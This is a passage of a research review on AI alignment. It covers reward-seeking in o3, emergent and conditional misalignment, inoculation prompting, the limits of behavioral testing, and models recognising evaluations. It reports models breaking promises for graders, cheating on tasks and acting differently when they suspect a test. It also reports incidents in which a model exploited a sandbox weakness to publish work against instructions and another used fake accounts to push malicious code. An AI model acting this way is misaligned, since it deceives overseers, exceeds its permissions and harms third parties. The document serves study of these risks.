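| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
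|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late model had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so its 87% afterward does not show that the documents taught it to lie. Nearly all of the gap comes from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any documents about honesty make a model somewhat more honest, and that the grader's preference then adds to or subtracts from this effect. In a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

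The researchers also tested models that others had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tests. This training increased reward-seeking in both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. For one style feature, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

### Limits of the belief test

The results apply only to the kinds of task that Højmark and colleagues tested, almost all of which involved code. A model might attend to the grader when programming and to the user in ordinary conversation. The figures also don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, because the o3 models tested had no safety training.

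Some models rarely recalled the documents while working on certain tasks, so a small gap can mean that the model never used the belief. The researchers matched the two sides' documents in number, length and tone, but could not rule out that some other difference favored one side. They tested whether longer reasoning or better learning from the documents could explain the trend in o3, and concluded that neither was enough.

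*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not replicate. This was a course project, so it is weaker evidence than the o3 study, but it is a reason not to assume that every such training run makes a model reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have differed in length, variety or the graders used, and the two studies don't show which of these matters.

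### How traits spread during training

Adding variety was the remedy in CoinRun, but in language models it may also have an unwanted effect, which depends on how traits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers verified it on several training pipelines and models.

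*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population. In a simple case, a share p of a model's answers has some trait. Training then multiplies the frequency of each answer by a factor that is larger for better-rewarded answers. If this factor averages w₁ for answers with the trait, w₀ for those without it and w for all answers, then

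change in p = p × (1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀) / w

With p = 10%, w₁ = 1.2 and w₀ = 1, the trait's share rises to about 11.8% in one step. The trait spreads as long as it tends to occur in answers that do well, even if it isn't what earned the reward. If no answer has the trait, p is zero and it cannot spread. In a simulation where a trait was related to the quality of answers but did not itself count towards the reward, the equation tracked the trait's spread very closely.

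More varied training, with the same amount of computing power, may favor strategies that work across many environments. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training updates, divided evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced by 1,000 updates if there are ten environments, but by only ten updates if there are 1,000. A strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced by all 10,000 updates in both cases.

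"Work out what the grader wants and provide it" is a strategy of this kind. *Physics of RL* explores it in a simplified mathematical model, where reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be. The o3 results are compatible with this hypothesis, but they compare stages of a single run, so they cannot separate the effect of variety from that of longer training.

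### Which kind of variety helps

Varied training should also favor "do what the user wants" over narrow tricks, because that strategy works across environments too. The hypothesis is therefore worrying only because variety alone does not determine which of the two general strategies an agent learns.

Moving the coin helped because an agent that ran to the end then lost reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader loses no reward, however many tasks the developer adds. If the grader rewards what users want, seeking reward and serving users score equally well. If the grader makes a mistake, seeking reward scores higher, so training favors the wrong strategy. The reward-seeking model scores lower only if it mispredicts what the grader rewards, and training may then correct its predictions without changing its strategy. A developer could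 use a better grader, but the model can learn to predict that one too.

More variety appeared to help in one part of the same study. The researchers were developing a version of gpt-oss-120b meant to please users, and its preference for the grader shrank as they made the training data more diverse and trained for longer. In these data, users, graders and leadership openly disagreed, and the researchers kept only examples in which the model had sided with the user. They then trained the model to imitate those examples instead of rewarding it for its own attempts. Every added example therefore separated pleasing the user from pleasing the grader and showed the intended answer, much like the single-failure claimants. Adding more programming tasks on which the grader and the user agree would not have the same effect.

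Adding varied training cases is still a good remedy for a shortcut that fails in some of those cases, as the coin experiments show, but it works poorly against a strategy that adapts to whatever the developer rewards.

### Whether these systems have goals

One objection to all this research is that "goal" only loosely describes what a trained network does. Langosco and colleagues noted that other goals could explain the CoinRun agent's behavior, such as heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. They tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

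The agent also had a second component, which estimated during training how much reward would follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and seeing a coin had no discernible effect on them. The first component therefore behaved as if the aim were to move right, and the second as if it were to reach the wall, so even in this simple system it is unclear what "the agent's goal" refers to.

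Langosco and colleagues suggest defining goal misgeneralization by behavior alone. Their method compares two explanations of the agent's path: the agent is trying to reach some target, or it is following a fixed set of responses with no target. If the first explains the path better and the agent still earns little reward, its goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid where any square could be a target, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the wrong square had a target, and 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. In larger environments, the possible targets are hard to list and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

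*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* takes a similar approach to language models. It uses "motivations" to predict a system's output from its input, without assuming that anything inside the system resembles a motivation. A motivation in this sense can be as minor as closing every open bracket. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the current vocabulary holds back research. He proposes describing models by their "cognitive patterns", the computations that influence what they do in particular contexts, and hopes that such terms will better match what training changes.

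The word "goal" is disputed, but the main findings would be true even if neither system had anything that deserved the name. They describe what happens when someone changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. The CoinRun agent moved right whether or not the coin was there. With o3, swapping one set of documents for another changed how often the late model broke its promise by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early model.

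Behavior of this kind can't show why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might treat the grader's approval as an end in itself, or might seek it to avoid being modified, so that it can pursue something else later. Their test gives the same result in both cases. The two kinds of model would behave differently only when the grader could no longer affect anything the model was pursuing, because a model that had sought approval for protection would then have no reason to keep seeking it.

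## Language models that misbehave only in certain contexts

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when training never rewards anything bad, as with the CoinRun agent. Language models sometimes train on bad examples, such as unsafe code or wrong medical advice, and the bad behavior can then spread to subjects those examples never mention. Some of the methods developers use to stop this leave a model that behaves well on ordinary questions but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

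### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a comparatively small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, without any note that the code was unsafe. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

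The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A model's answers to the same question vary, so researchers collect many of them. A second language model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

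The rate depends heavily on the questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives 5.9% for the same experiment with a larger set of questions, and 40% for models that other researchers fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual method overestimates the effect because it counts some answers that do not show a broad change in behavior. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, although a rise from 0% to 20% on the same questions is clear evidence of a change.

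The 6,000 examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm the user". A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained other models on the same insecure code, but in these examples the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models seemed to behave well on other subjects, presumably because the request gave a harmless reason for the code.

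### Three ways to limit the spread

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three interventions against emergent misalignment. They asked each model the eight questions in their ordinary form, and again with a cue that was a feature of the training data. For models trained on code, for instance, the cue was an instruction to format the answer like code. They call a model conditionally misaligned if it misbehaves only when such cues are present.

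One intervention mixes harmless examples into the training data. The researchers combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They also wrote recipes in which every fish dish was poisonous and every other dish was safe, and used questions about fishing or the sea as the cue.

Another intervention comes after the damage. The researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations.

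The last intervention, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior. The instruction is left out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they included an instruction to speak Spanish during training, the model later answered in English without it but still often used capitals.

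Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general. The training signal would then fade as it did for the image networks. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 95%, for instance, each example's pull towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

The table shows some of the rates of misaligned answers that Dubiński and colleagues found. The fifth row comes from their new test of the legitimate requests for insecure code, which work much like inoculation.

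| Intervention | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations mixed with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Harmless conversations mixed with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Safe recipes mixed with 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
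| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Inoculation against insecure code | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | up to 31% |
| Inoculation against false trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 21.6% |

The cues alone don't explain the misbehavior. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the coding instruction, and models trained on secure code gave almost none when the questions resembled requests for teaching material. With a cue, the fine-tuned models misbehaved as broadly as untreated ones, giving harmful advice and endorsing extreme views on subjects unrelated to code.

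The amount of remaining misbehavior differs between rows, however. The 0.41% after 10,000 harmless conversations is roughly ten answers out of 2,400, so this intervention removed nearly all of the misbehavior the researchers could measure. Legitimate requests left clear misbehavior in GPT-4.1 but almost none in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time with the same cue.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a more realistic experiment at Anthropic, in which a model learned to cheat on its tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more generally. Later safety training on chat conversations reduced its misalignment to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

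### Rules that fit the same examples

Each intervention adds or changes training examples, and the result depends on which rules those examples exclude. For the mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, at least four rules are worth comparing:

| Rule | Fits the insecure code | Fits the harmless conversations | Ordinary questions | Questions in coding format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never misbehave | no | yes | good answers | good answers |
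| Misbehave everywhere | yes | no | bad answers | bad answers |
| Write insecure code, otherwise behave well | yes | yes | good answers | good answers |
| Misbehave whenever a prompt resembles a coding task | yes | yes | good answers | bad answers |

The harmless conversations rule out "misbehave everywhere", but the last two rules both fit all the data. Questions in coding format with good answers would distinguish them, but the mixture contains few or none. When the harmless conversations come in a separate, later stage, the examples in that stage fit both "never misbehave" and "misbehave only in contexts like code". The eight ordinary questions don't distinguish these rules either, because both predict good answers.

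This may explain why dilution did so little when a cue was present. Reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate under the coding instruction only from 25.0% to 22.3%. The harmless conversations made coding prompts less common, but nearly every coding prompt in the data still came with a bad answer. For the library, the equivalent would be adding thousands of adult visitors to a log that has no children with good cards.

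A close contrast between good and bad examples doesn't always fully specify a rule. The safe and poisonous recipes had the same form, so the data clearly marked fish as the difference. But every example was a recipe, so the data didn't show whether the model should also misbehave when someone feels bored on a fishing trip, and GPT-4o sometimes did.

A broader set of questions can still miss the decisive cases. Domingues and colleagues compiled 3,202 test items, but they exclude any item from the same subject area as the fine-tuning data. This suits their aim of measuring how far misbehavior spreads beyond that area, but it also removes some of the prompts most likely to reveal conditional misalignment.

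### Cues that were hard to predict

Someone who knows that a model was trained on insecure code could guess that coding prompts need testing. Inoculation prompting led to cues much harder to guess. After GPT-4.1 was inoculated by training it on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, it also misbehaved under system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that merely asked it to be honest or seek the truth. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

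In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers when a question asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten copies with an inoculation prompt about role-play. Seven of them made this claim at most 1% of the time when there was no system prompt.

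When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial under prompts with a similar meaning, prompts with the opposite meaning, and some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Telling the model never to do what the inoculation prompt had requested could therefore bring the behavior back.

Copies that differed only in their random seed also responded to different cues. Under one prompt, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in 90% of answers, so an audit of one copy would reveal little about another. The hundred copies of BERT had varied in a similar way. With a different inoculation prompt, the pattern changed again, and only close paraphrases of that prompt worked as cues.

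Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) reproduced the basic result in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, using a different model family, Qwen2.5, and five sets of bad advice. The smaller of their two models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored. Because that prompt explicitly instructs the model to be malicious, some of the misaligned answers in the 48.1% may just be the model following the instruction.

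They mainly wanted to know which other prompts bring the behavior back. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it began its answer and compared this with its average activity on the training examples. The more similar the two were, the more the model misbehaved, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. The difference was larger when the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, with correlations of 0.90 for internal activity and −0.24 for the text.

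This could explain why an opposite instruction works as a cue, if the model represents it much like the original. The evidence is only correlational, though, and the researchers chose the network layer where the correlation was highest. The method also requires access to the model's internals and knowledge of the training prompt, so a developer can use it to rank suspicious prompts, but an outsider who knows nothing about the training can't.

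### How much misbehavior remains

The case for these interventions is that they greatly reduce misbehavior in most situations. Tan and colleagues found that one general inoculation prompt strongly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets. The models still learned the narrow task and showed no noticeable loss of general ability. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that misalignment fell from around 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three small models. Some of the protection persisted even with the inoculation prompt present, unlike in the Hitler experiment.

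The method has also been used beyond small experiments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning similar to its real training, and has begun using it to train Claude. Research from Anthropic's fellowship program presents the method as an option when better oversight would be too difficult or expensive, since it lets developers get something useful from flawed data.

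How much a remaining cue matters depends on how often it occurs. If a share q of prompts contains one, then

overall rate = q × (rate with a cue) + (1 − q) × (rate without a cue)

For GPT-4o trained on the mixture with 20% insecure code, the two rates are 22.3% on prompts that look like code and at most 0.4% on other prompts. If 1% of prompts look like code, the overall rate is at most about 0.6%. If 30% do, it is about 7%. Both overall rates are well below the untreated model's 20% on ordinary questions, but they apply only if people ask questions as provocative as the eight in the test.

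Some of the cues are common. People often use language models for programming, and a company might well tell its chatbot to be truthful. Other cues require an unlikely combination, such as the Hitler experiment's special answer format together with a particular kind of instruction. A developer can avoid reusing the inoculation prompt, but may not be able to stop customers from writing system prompts that resemble it.

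When the cue is present, an inoculated model can also behave worse than one that was never inoculated. When the researchers restored the role-play prompt, the models inoculated with it claimed to be Hitler almost every time, while models without inoculation never did. Dubiński and colleagues also describe a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the prompts that inoculated best were the strongest cues afterwards. If that holds generally, developers can't avoid the problem by choosing a better prompt.

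Inoculation may appear to work partly because models tie what they learn to a fixed sentence in the training prompt, even an irrelevant one. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, added such sentences to training prompts, including a fact about Venus. In several of their seven setups, models showed less of some learned traits, including desirable ones, once the sentence was removed, apparently because they had tied those traits to it.

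To reduce the effect, Riché and Warncke replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings. This often restored the desirable trait, but in most setups the undesirable one increased too. With insecure code, the rephrased prompts no longer reduced emergent misalignment at all.

Their experiments used weaker models and one training run per condition, and they could not determine how much of the benefit the general effect explains. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Tan and colleagues found that prompts describing the bad behavior protected GPT-4.1 from the effects of insecure code, while irrelevant prompts did not.

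Suppressing a bad behavior doesn't teach a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims. A good model has to reject the claim and give the right answer, but inoculation prompting rarely produced such corrections.

### Variants and later remedies

In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, unlike in most of these experiments, the model learns from answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false trivia answers under such a prompt and then trained it on them. When they restored the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned ones under the related prompts they tried. Training on self-written answers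 also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B.

Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the restored prompt was 3.1% with reasoning and 18.4% in the comparison experiment without it. The reasoning includes a statement that the user wants a false answer, which may provide a harmless explanation for each lie. These experiments imitate only parts of reinforcement learning, and nobody has yet thoroughly tested how much conditional misalignment remains after the full process.

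Alex Mallen points out that general inoculation prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while earlier fine-tuning experiments on cheating needed prompts that described the exact form of cheating. Developers can write such specific prompts only if they already know how the model will cheat.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid accidental cues by inventing a word for the context in which misbehavior is allowed. Since the word appears nowhere else, ordinary prompts shouldn't resemble it. They first trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents explaining the word, then fine-tuned it on risky advice under a prompt containing it. In tests without the word, broad misalignment was 17%, compared with 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents.

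However, ordinary inoculation prompting reduced broad misalignment about as much as the new method did, and it reduced risky advice more. The new method also did not work reliably in two other models from the same family, one smaller and one larger. Even without the invented word, prompts similar to those in training brought back some misbehavior, so the word did not solve the problem it was meant to solve.

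*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combines inoculation with examples in which the model reports on itself. In GPT-4.1, this reduced the spread of misbehavior from the inoculation prompt to related prompts.

The most direct remedy supplies the missing decisive cases. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, started with three inoculated models that behaved well by default but gave misaligned answers 28.9 to 40.4% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored. Their method has three steps:

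1. Collect 200 answers from the inoculated model without any system prompt.
2. Add the inoculation prompt to each question, but keep the answer the model gave without it.
3. Fine-tune the model on these pairs.

The new examples fit the rule "never misbehave" but not "misbehave when this prompt is present". When the prompt was restored, misalignment was 96 to 100% lower than before. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions reduced it only partly, so the choice of examples mattered more than the extra training, as it had for the welfare networks.

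The improvement also carried over to prompts that were not in the new examples. Gautam and colleagues tested 17 others, including paraphrases and indirect descriptions of a harmful character, and nearly all produced misaligned answers at most 4% of the time. The main exception was a prompt that openly asked for malice, when given to models trained on medical or financial advice. Developers can use this method when they know the inoculation prompt, which they normally do because they wrote it. The method would be harder to use on bad examples that entered the training data unnoticed, because developers would not know which cue to include.

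Consistency training can create new weaknesses. In a separate experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained a model to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. They then tested whether facts about a notorious person, such as a dictator, could make it adopt that person's views. Training raised the model's average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after.

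## What good behavior can and cannot show about a model's alignment

Inferring that a model is aligned because it behaved well in every test can go wrong in the same way as inferring that a network has learned the welfare rule because it is 99% accurate. The inoculated models, for example, gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and a developer who had asked them nothing else could easily have concluded that they were aligned. However, developers know a good deal about how language models learn, which may give their inference more support than it had in Bench-Capon's case.

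### A proof that tests cannot single out one rule

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned the doubt about this inference into a theorem. In this framework, a model's rule gives the probability of each action, given the conversation so far and any cues about whether the model is in a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes the model in only a finite number of conversations.
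- The rules that the model might have learned include some that respond to cues about being in a test.
- At least two of the possible rules agree in every tested conversation but disagree in others.

Therefore, no test of behavior can determine which of those two rules the model has learned. The probability of a test transcript depends on the tester's questions and the model's answers. Both rules give the same answers with the same probabilities, so each transcript is as likely under one rule as under the other, and no method of scoring transcripts can tell the rules apart.

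The conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumption that two rules agree in every test. The library's log could not settle the age condition for the same reason. The proof doesn't use the assumption about cues. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional, and justifies the assumption that two rules agree by arguing that language models are large enough to represent so many rules that some will agree on any finite set of tests. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce the bad rule in such a pair.

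Cues make the problem worse in practice because a model that responds to them can answer the same question one way in a test and another way in real use. In the library, filling the empty row would have removed the uncertainty, but here even a test with every possible question could miss the difference.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a field of lava. In every test layout, visible guardrails surround the bridge. One agent always avoids the lava, while a second does so only where it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%.

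One objection is that training favors simple rules, and a rule that checks for a test before acting is more complicated than one that doesn't. In reply, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a "refuse" label when told in its system prompt that it was being evaluated, and a "comply" label when told that it was in normal use. It did so on every new question.

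This shows that a language model can easily learn such a switch. But no rule without a switch would have fitted this model's training data, while the objection is about models whose data fit both kinds of rule. The model had also apparently learned to react to particular words instead of recognising evaluations. With reworded system prompts, it usually gave no valid label, and it gave the "refuse" label about equally often for both settings (458 and 501 times out of 1,440).

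### How much a passed test changes the odds

Developers don't need to identify a model's rule with certainty. They need to know how probable it is that the model is aligned, and Bayes' rule describes how a passed test should change their estimate:

odds after passing = odds before × P(passing if aligned) / P(passing if misaligned)

Suppose a developer thinks that alignment is nine times as likely as misalignment, that an aligned model is certain to pass all the tests, and that a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing them. If the model passes, the odds of alignment rise from 9:1 to 90:1. More tests of the same kind may then add almost no evidence, because the remaining misaligned rules are the ones that pass such tests. The theorem describes the limiting case, where aligned and misaligned models are equally likely to pass, so the odds don't change.

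The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely training was to produce a misaligned model and how likely such a model would be to pass.

### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every million uses. It has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 random tests without a failure, but over a billion uses it will fail about 1,000 times. Passing all 10,000 tests is compatible with as many as 300,000 failures per billion uses, by the earlier bound for clean tests. Developers would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once, and a person or program would have to judge every answer.

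A thousand failures in a billion conversations would be a minor nuisance if they were rude replies, but a disaster if they were break-ins to computer networks.

Targeted tests improve these figures greatly if the developer knows which situations to test. Suppose the fault occurs only when two instructions conflict in a particular way. This conflict arises in one of every 10,000 uses, and the model then does the wrong thing 1% of the time, so it again fails once per million uses. A test of 10,000 such conflicts would reveal about 100 failures.

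The calculation also assumes that failures occur independently and at a steady rate. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a fault triggered by an event, such as the passing of a law, could be absent from every earlier test and then appear in many conversations at once.

### How alignment differs from the earlier cases

Bench-Capon could test every condition of the welfare rule because he had written all six. Nobody has a complete list of conditions for alignment. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how their models should behave, but they use words like "honest" and "harmful", which take judgment to apply to a new case, and a model may have to decide between conflicting instructions.

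In July 2026, OpenAI reported an incident of this kind. Its staff had told an internal model to post the results of a programming task only to Slack, their workplace chat, but the task's materials said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the materials. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its work publicly. The Model Spec states which instruction should take priority, but writing a rule down doesn't ensure that the model has learned it or that anyone has tested it.

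Rare cases can also matter much more than they did for the welfare networks, where each mistake counted about the same. In a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards against misuse for hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case, in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

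Although a failure rate of 21% is not low, a test on typical uses would probably have missed it because the situation was unlike most conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Mythos 5.1, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

The other difference is that a language model may recognize a test. The files given to Bench-Capon's networks contained nothing to indicate whether a claimant was real. A conversation with a language model contains many possible clues that it is a test, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat. Since a feature of the prompt can trigger conditional misalignment, signs of a test could also trigger good behavior.

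### Whether models recognise tests

AISI tests new models before their release and presents recent findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports some of the figures. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

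The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed how Mythos 5.2 behaved. Interpreting the figure also requires a comparison with real use. If the model was just as suspicious in 96% of real conversations, its suspicion wouldn't help it distinguish them from tests.

Santos-Grueiro derives a limit from this idea. Let I be the information that the available cues give about the setting, measured in nats (a unit based on natural logarithms). Let V be the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any behavior. If both settings are equally common, then

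V ≤ √(2 × I)

If the cues let a model guess the setting correctly 60% of the time in both settings, I is about 0.02, and the probability of a behavior can differ between the two settings by at most about 20 percentage points. If the model guesses no better than chance, the probability can't differ at all. Making tests more realistic therefore limits how misleading they can be. But a difference of 20 points is far too large when the behavior is dangerous. To keep the difference below 0.1 percentage points, the model would have to guess correctly no more than about 50.05% of the time.

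There is some evidence that recognising a test affects what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, the tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much, so a reader can't tell whether the model would have behaved worse without it.

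A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how a model's behavior changed when it was told it was being tested. The task contained an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

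OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite difference in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use, where an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong.

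The two findings are compatible. The line in peralice's experiment stated both that there was a test and that it measured behavior, so Fable 5.2 had a good description of what the testers were looking for. A model that guesses a test's purpose wrongly can look worse than it is. Test results may therefore mislead in either direction, so a developer can't correct them by always assuming that real behavior is worse.

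After the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

### The case for trusting good behavior

Bench-Capon's networks started from random numbers and had to learn everything about the benefit from 2,400 cases. A language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text in which people discuss honesty, promises and cruelty. It may not need to learn each condition of good conduct from examples if it can learn to act like an honest and considerate person. Anthropic develops this idea in its persona selection model, a theory from 2026. According to this theory, pretraining, the initial training on text, teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant.

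Emergent misalignment is some of the best evidence for this view. If GPT-4o had learned each condition of good conduct separately, training it on insecure code should have made only its code worse. If a few thousand bad examples can bring out a generally malicious character, good examples should be able to bring out a generally decent one, even in situations the examples don't cover.

However, a model may have a concept without using it, as BERT did with subjects and objects. Conditional misalignment suggests that a model can also keep a bad character that appears only in some contexts, while answering ordinary questions as a good one. Anthropic is unsure whether later training also gives models goals that don't belong to any character. It also doubts that the theory will remain accurate as that training, which grew substantially during 2025, becomes longer and more intensive.

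Developers also know how they trained a model, which makes some rules much less plausible than others. "Behave well until 2031" fits every test so far, but nothing in ordinary training would favor it over "behave well". The behavioral selection model, a theory from December 2025, makes this reasoning systematic. In this theory, a motivation gains influence during training if the behavior it leads to earns reward, so researchers can ask how much reward each candidate motivation would have earned.

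This narrows the field but doesn't leave a single candidate. At least three kinds of model could earn the highest reward:

- one that wants the reward itself
- one that wants something else in the long run and behaves well so that its developers will deploy it
- one with a patchwork of habits that happen to suit the training tasks

If the graders sometimes make mistakes, a model that does what its developers want will earn less reward than one that does whatever the graders score highly. But training doesn't push models to the highest possible reward. Current models' behavior still depends heavily on pretraining, and the motivation developers intend may be prominent in the pretraining data because so much text describes it.

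Testing can rule out some of these candidates and leave a more dangerous one. Suppose developers offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking model will accept, and the developers will notice. A model that seeks deployment will decline if it understands the situation, and so will an aligned one. Passing this test is good evidence against reward-seeking, but almost none against deployment-seeking.

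Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines arguments of this kind to conclude that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. The company bases this conclusion on experience with earlier models, training processes that researchers deliberately designed to be adversarial, the particular training its models received, and its alignment tests.

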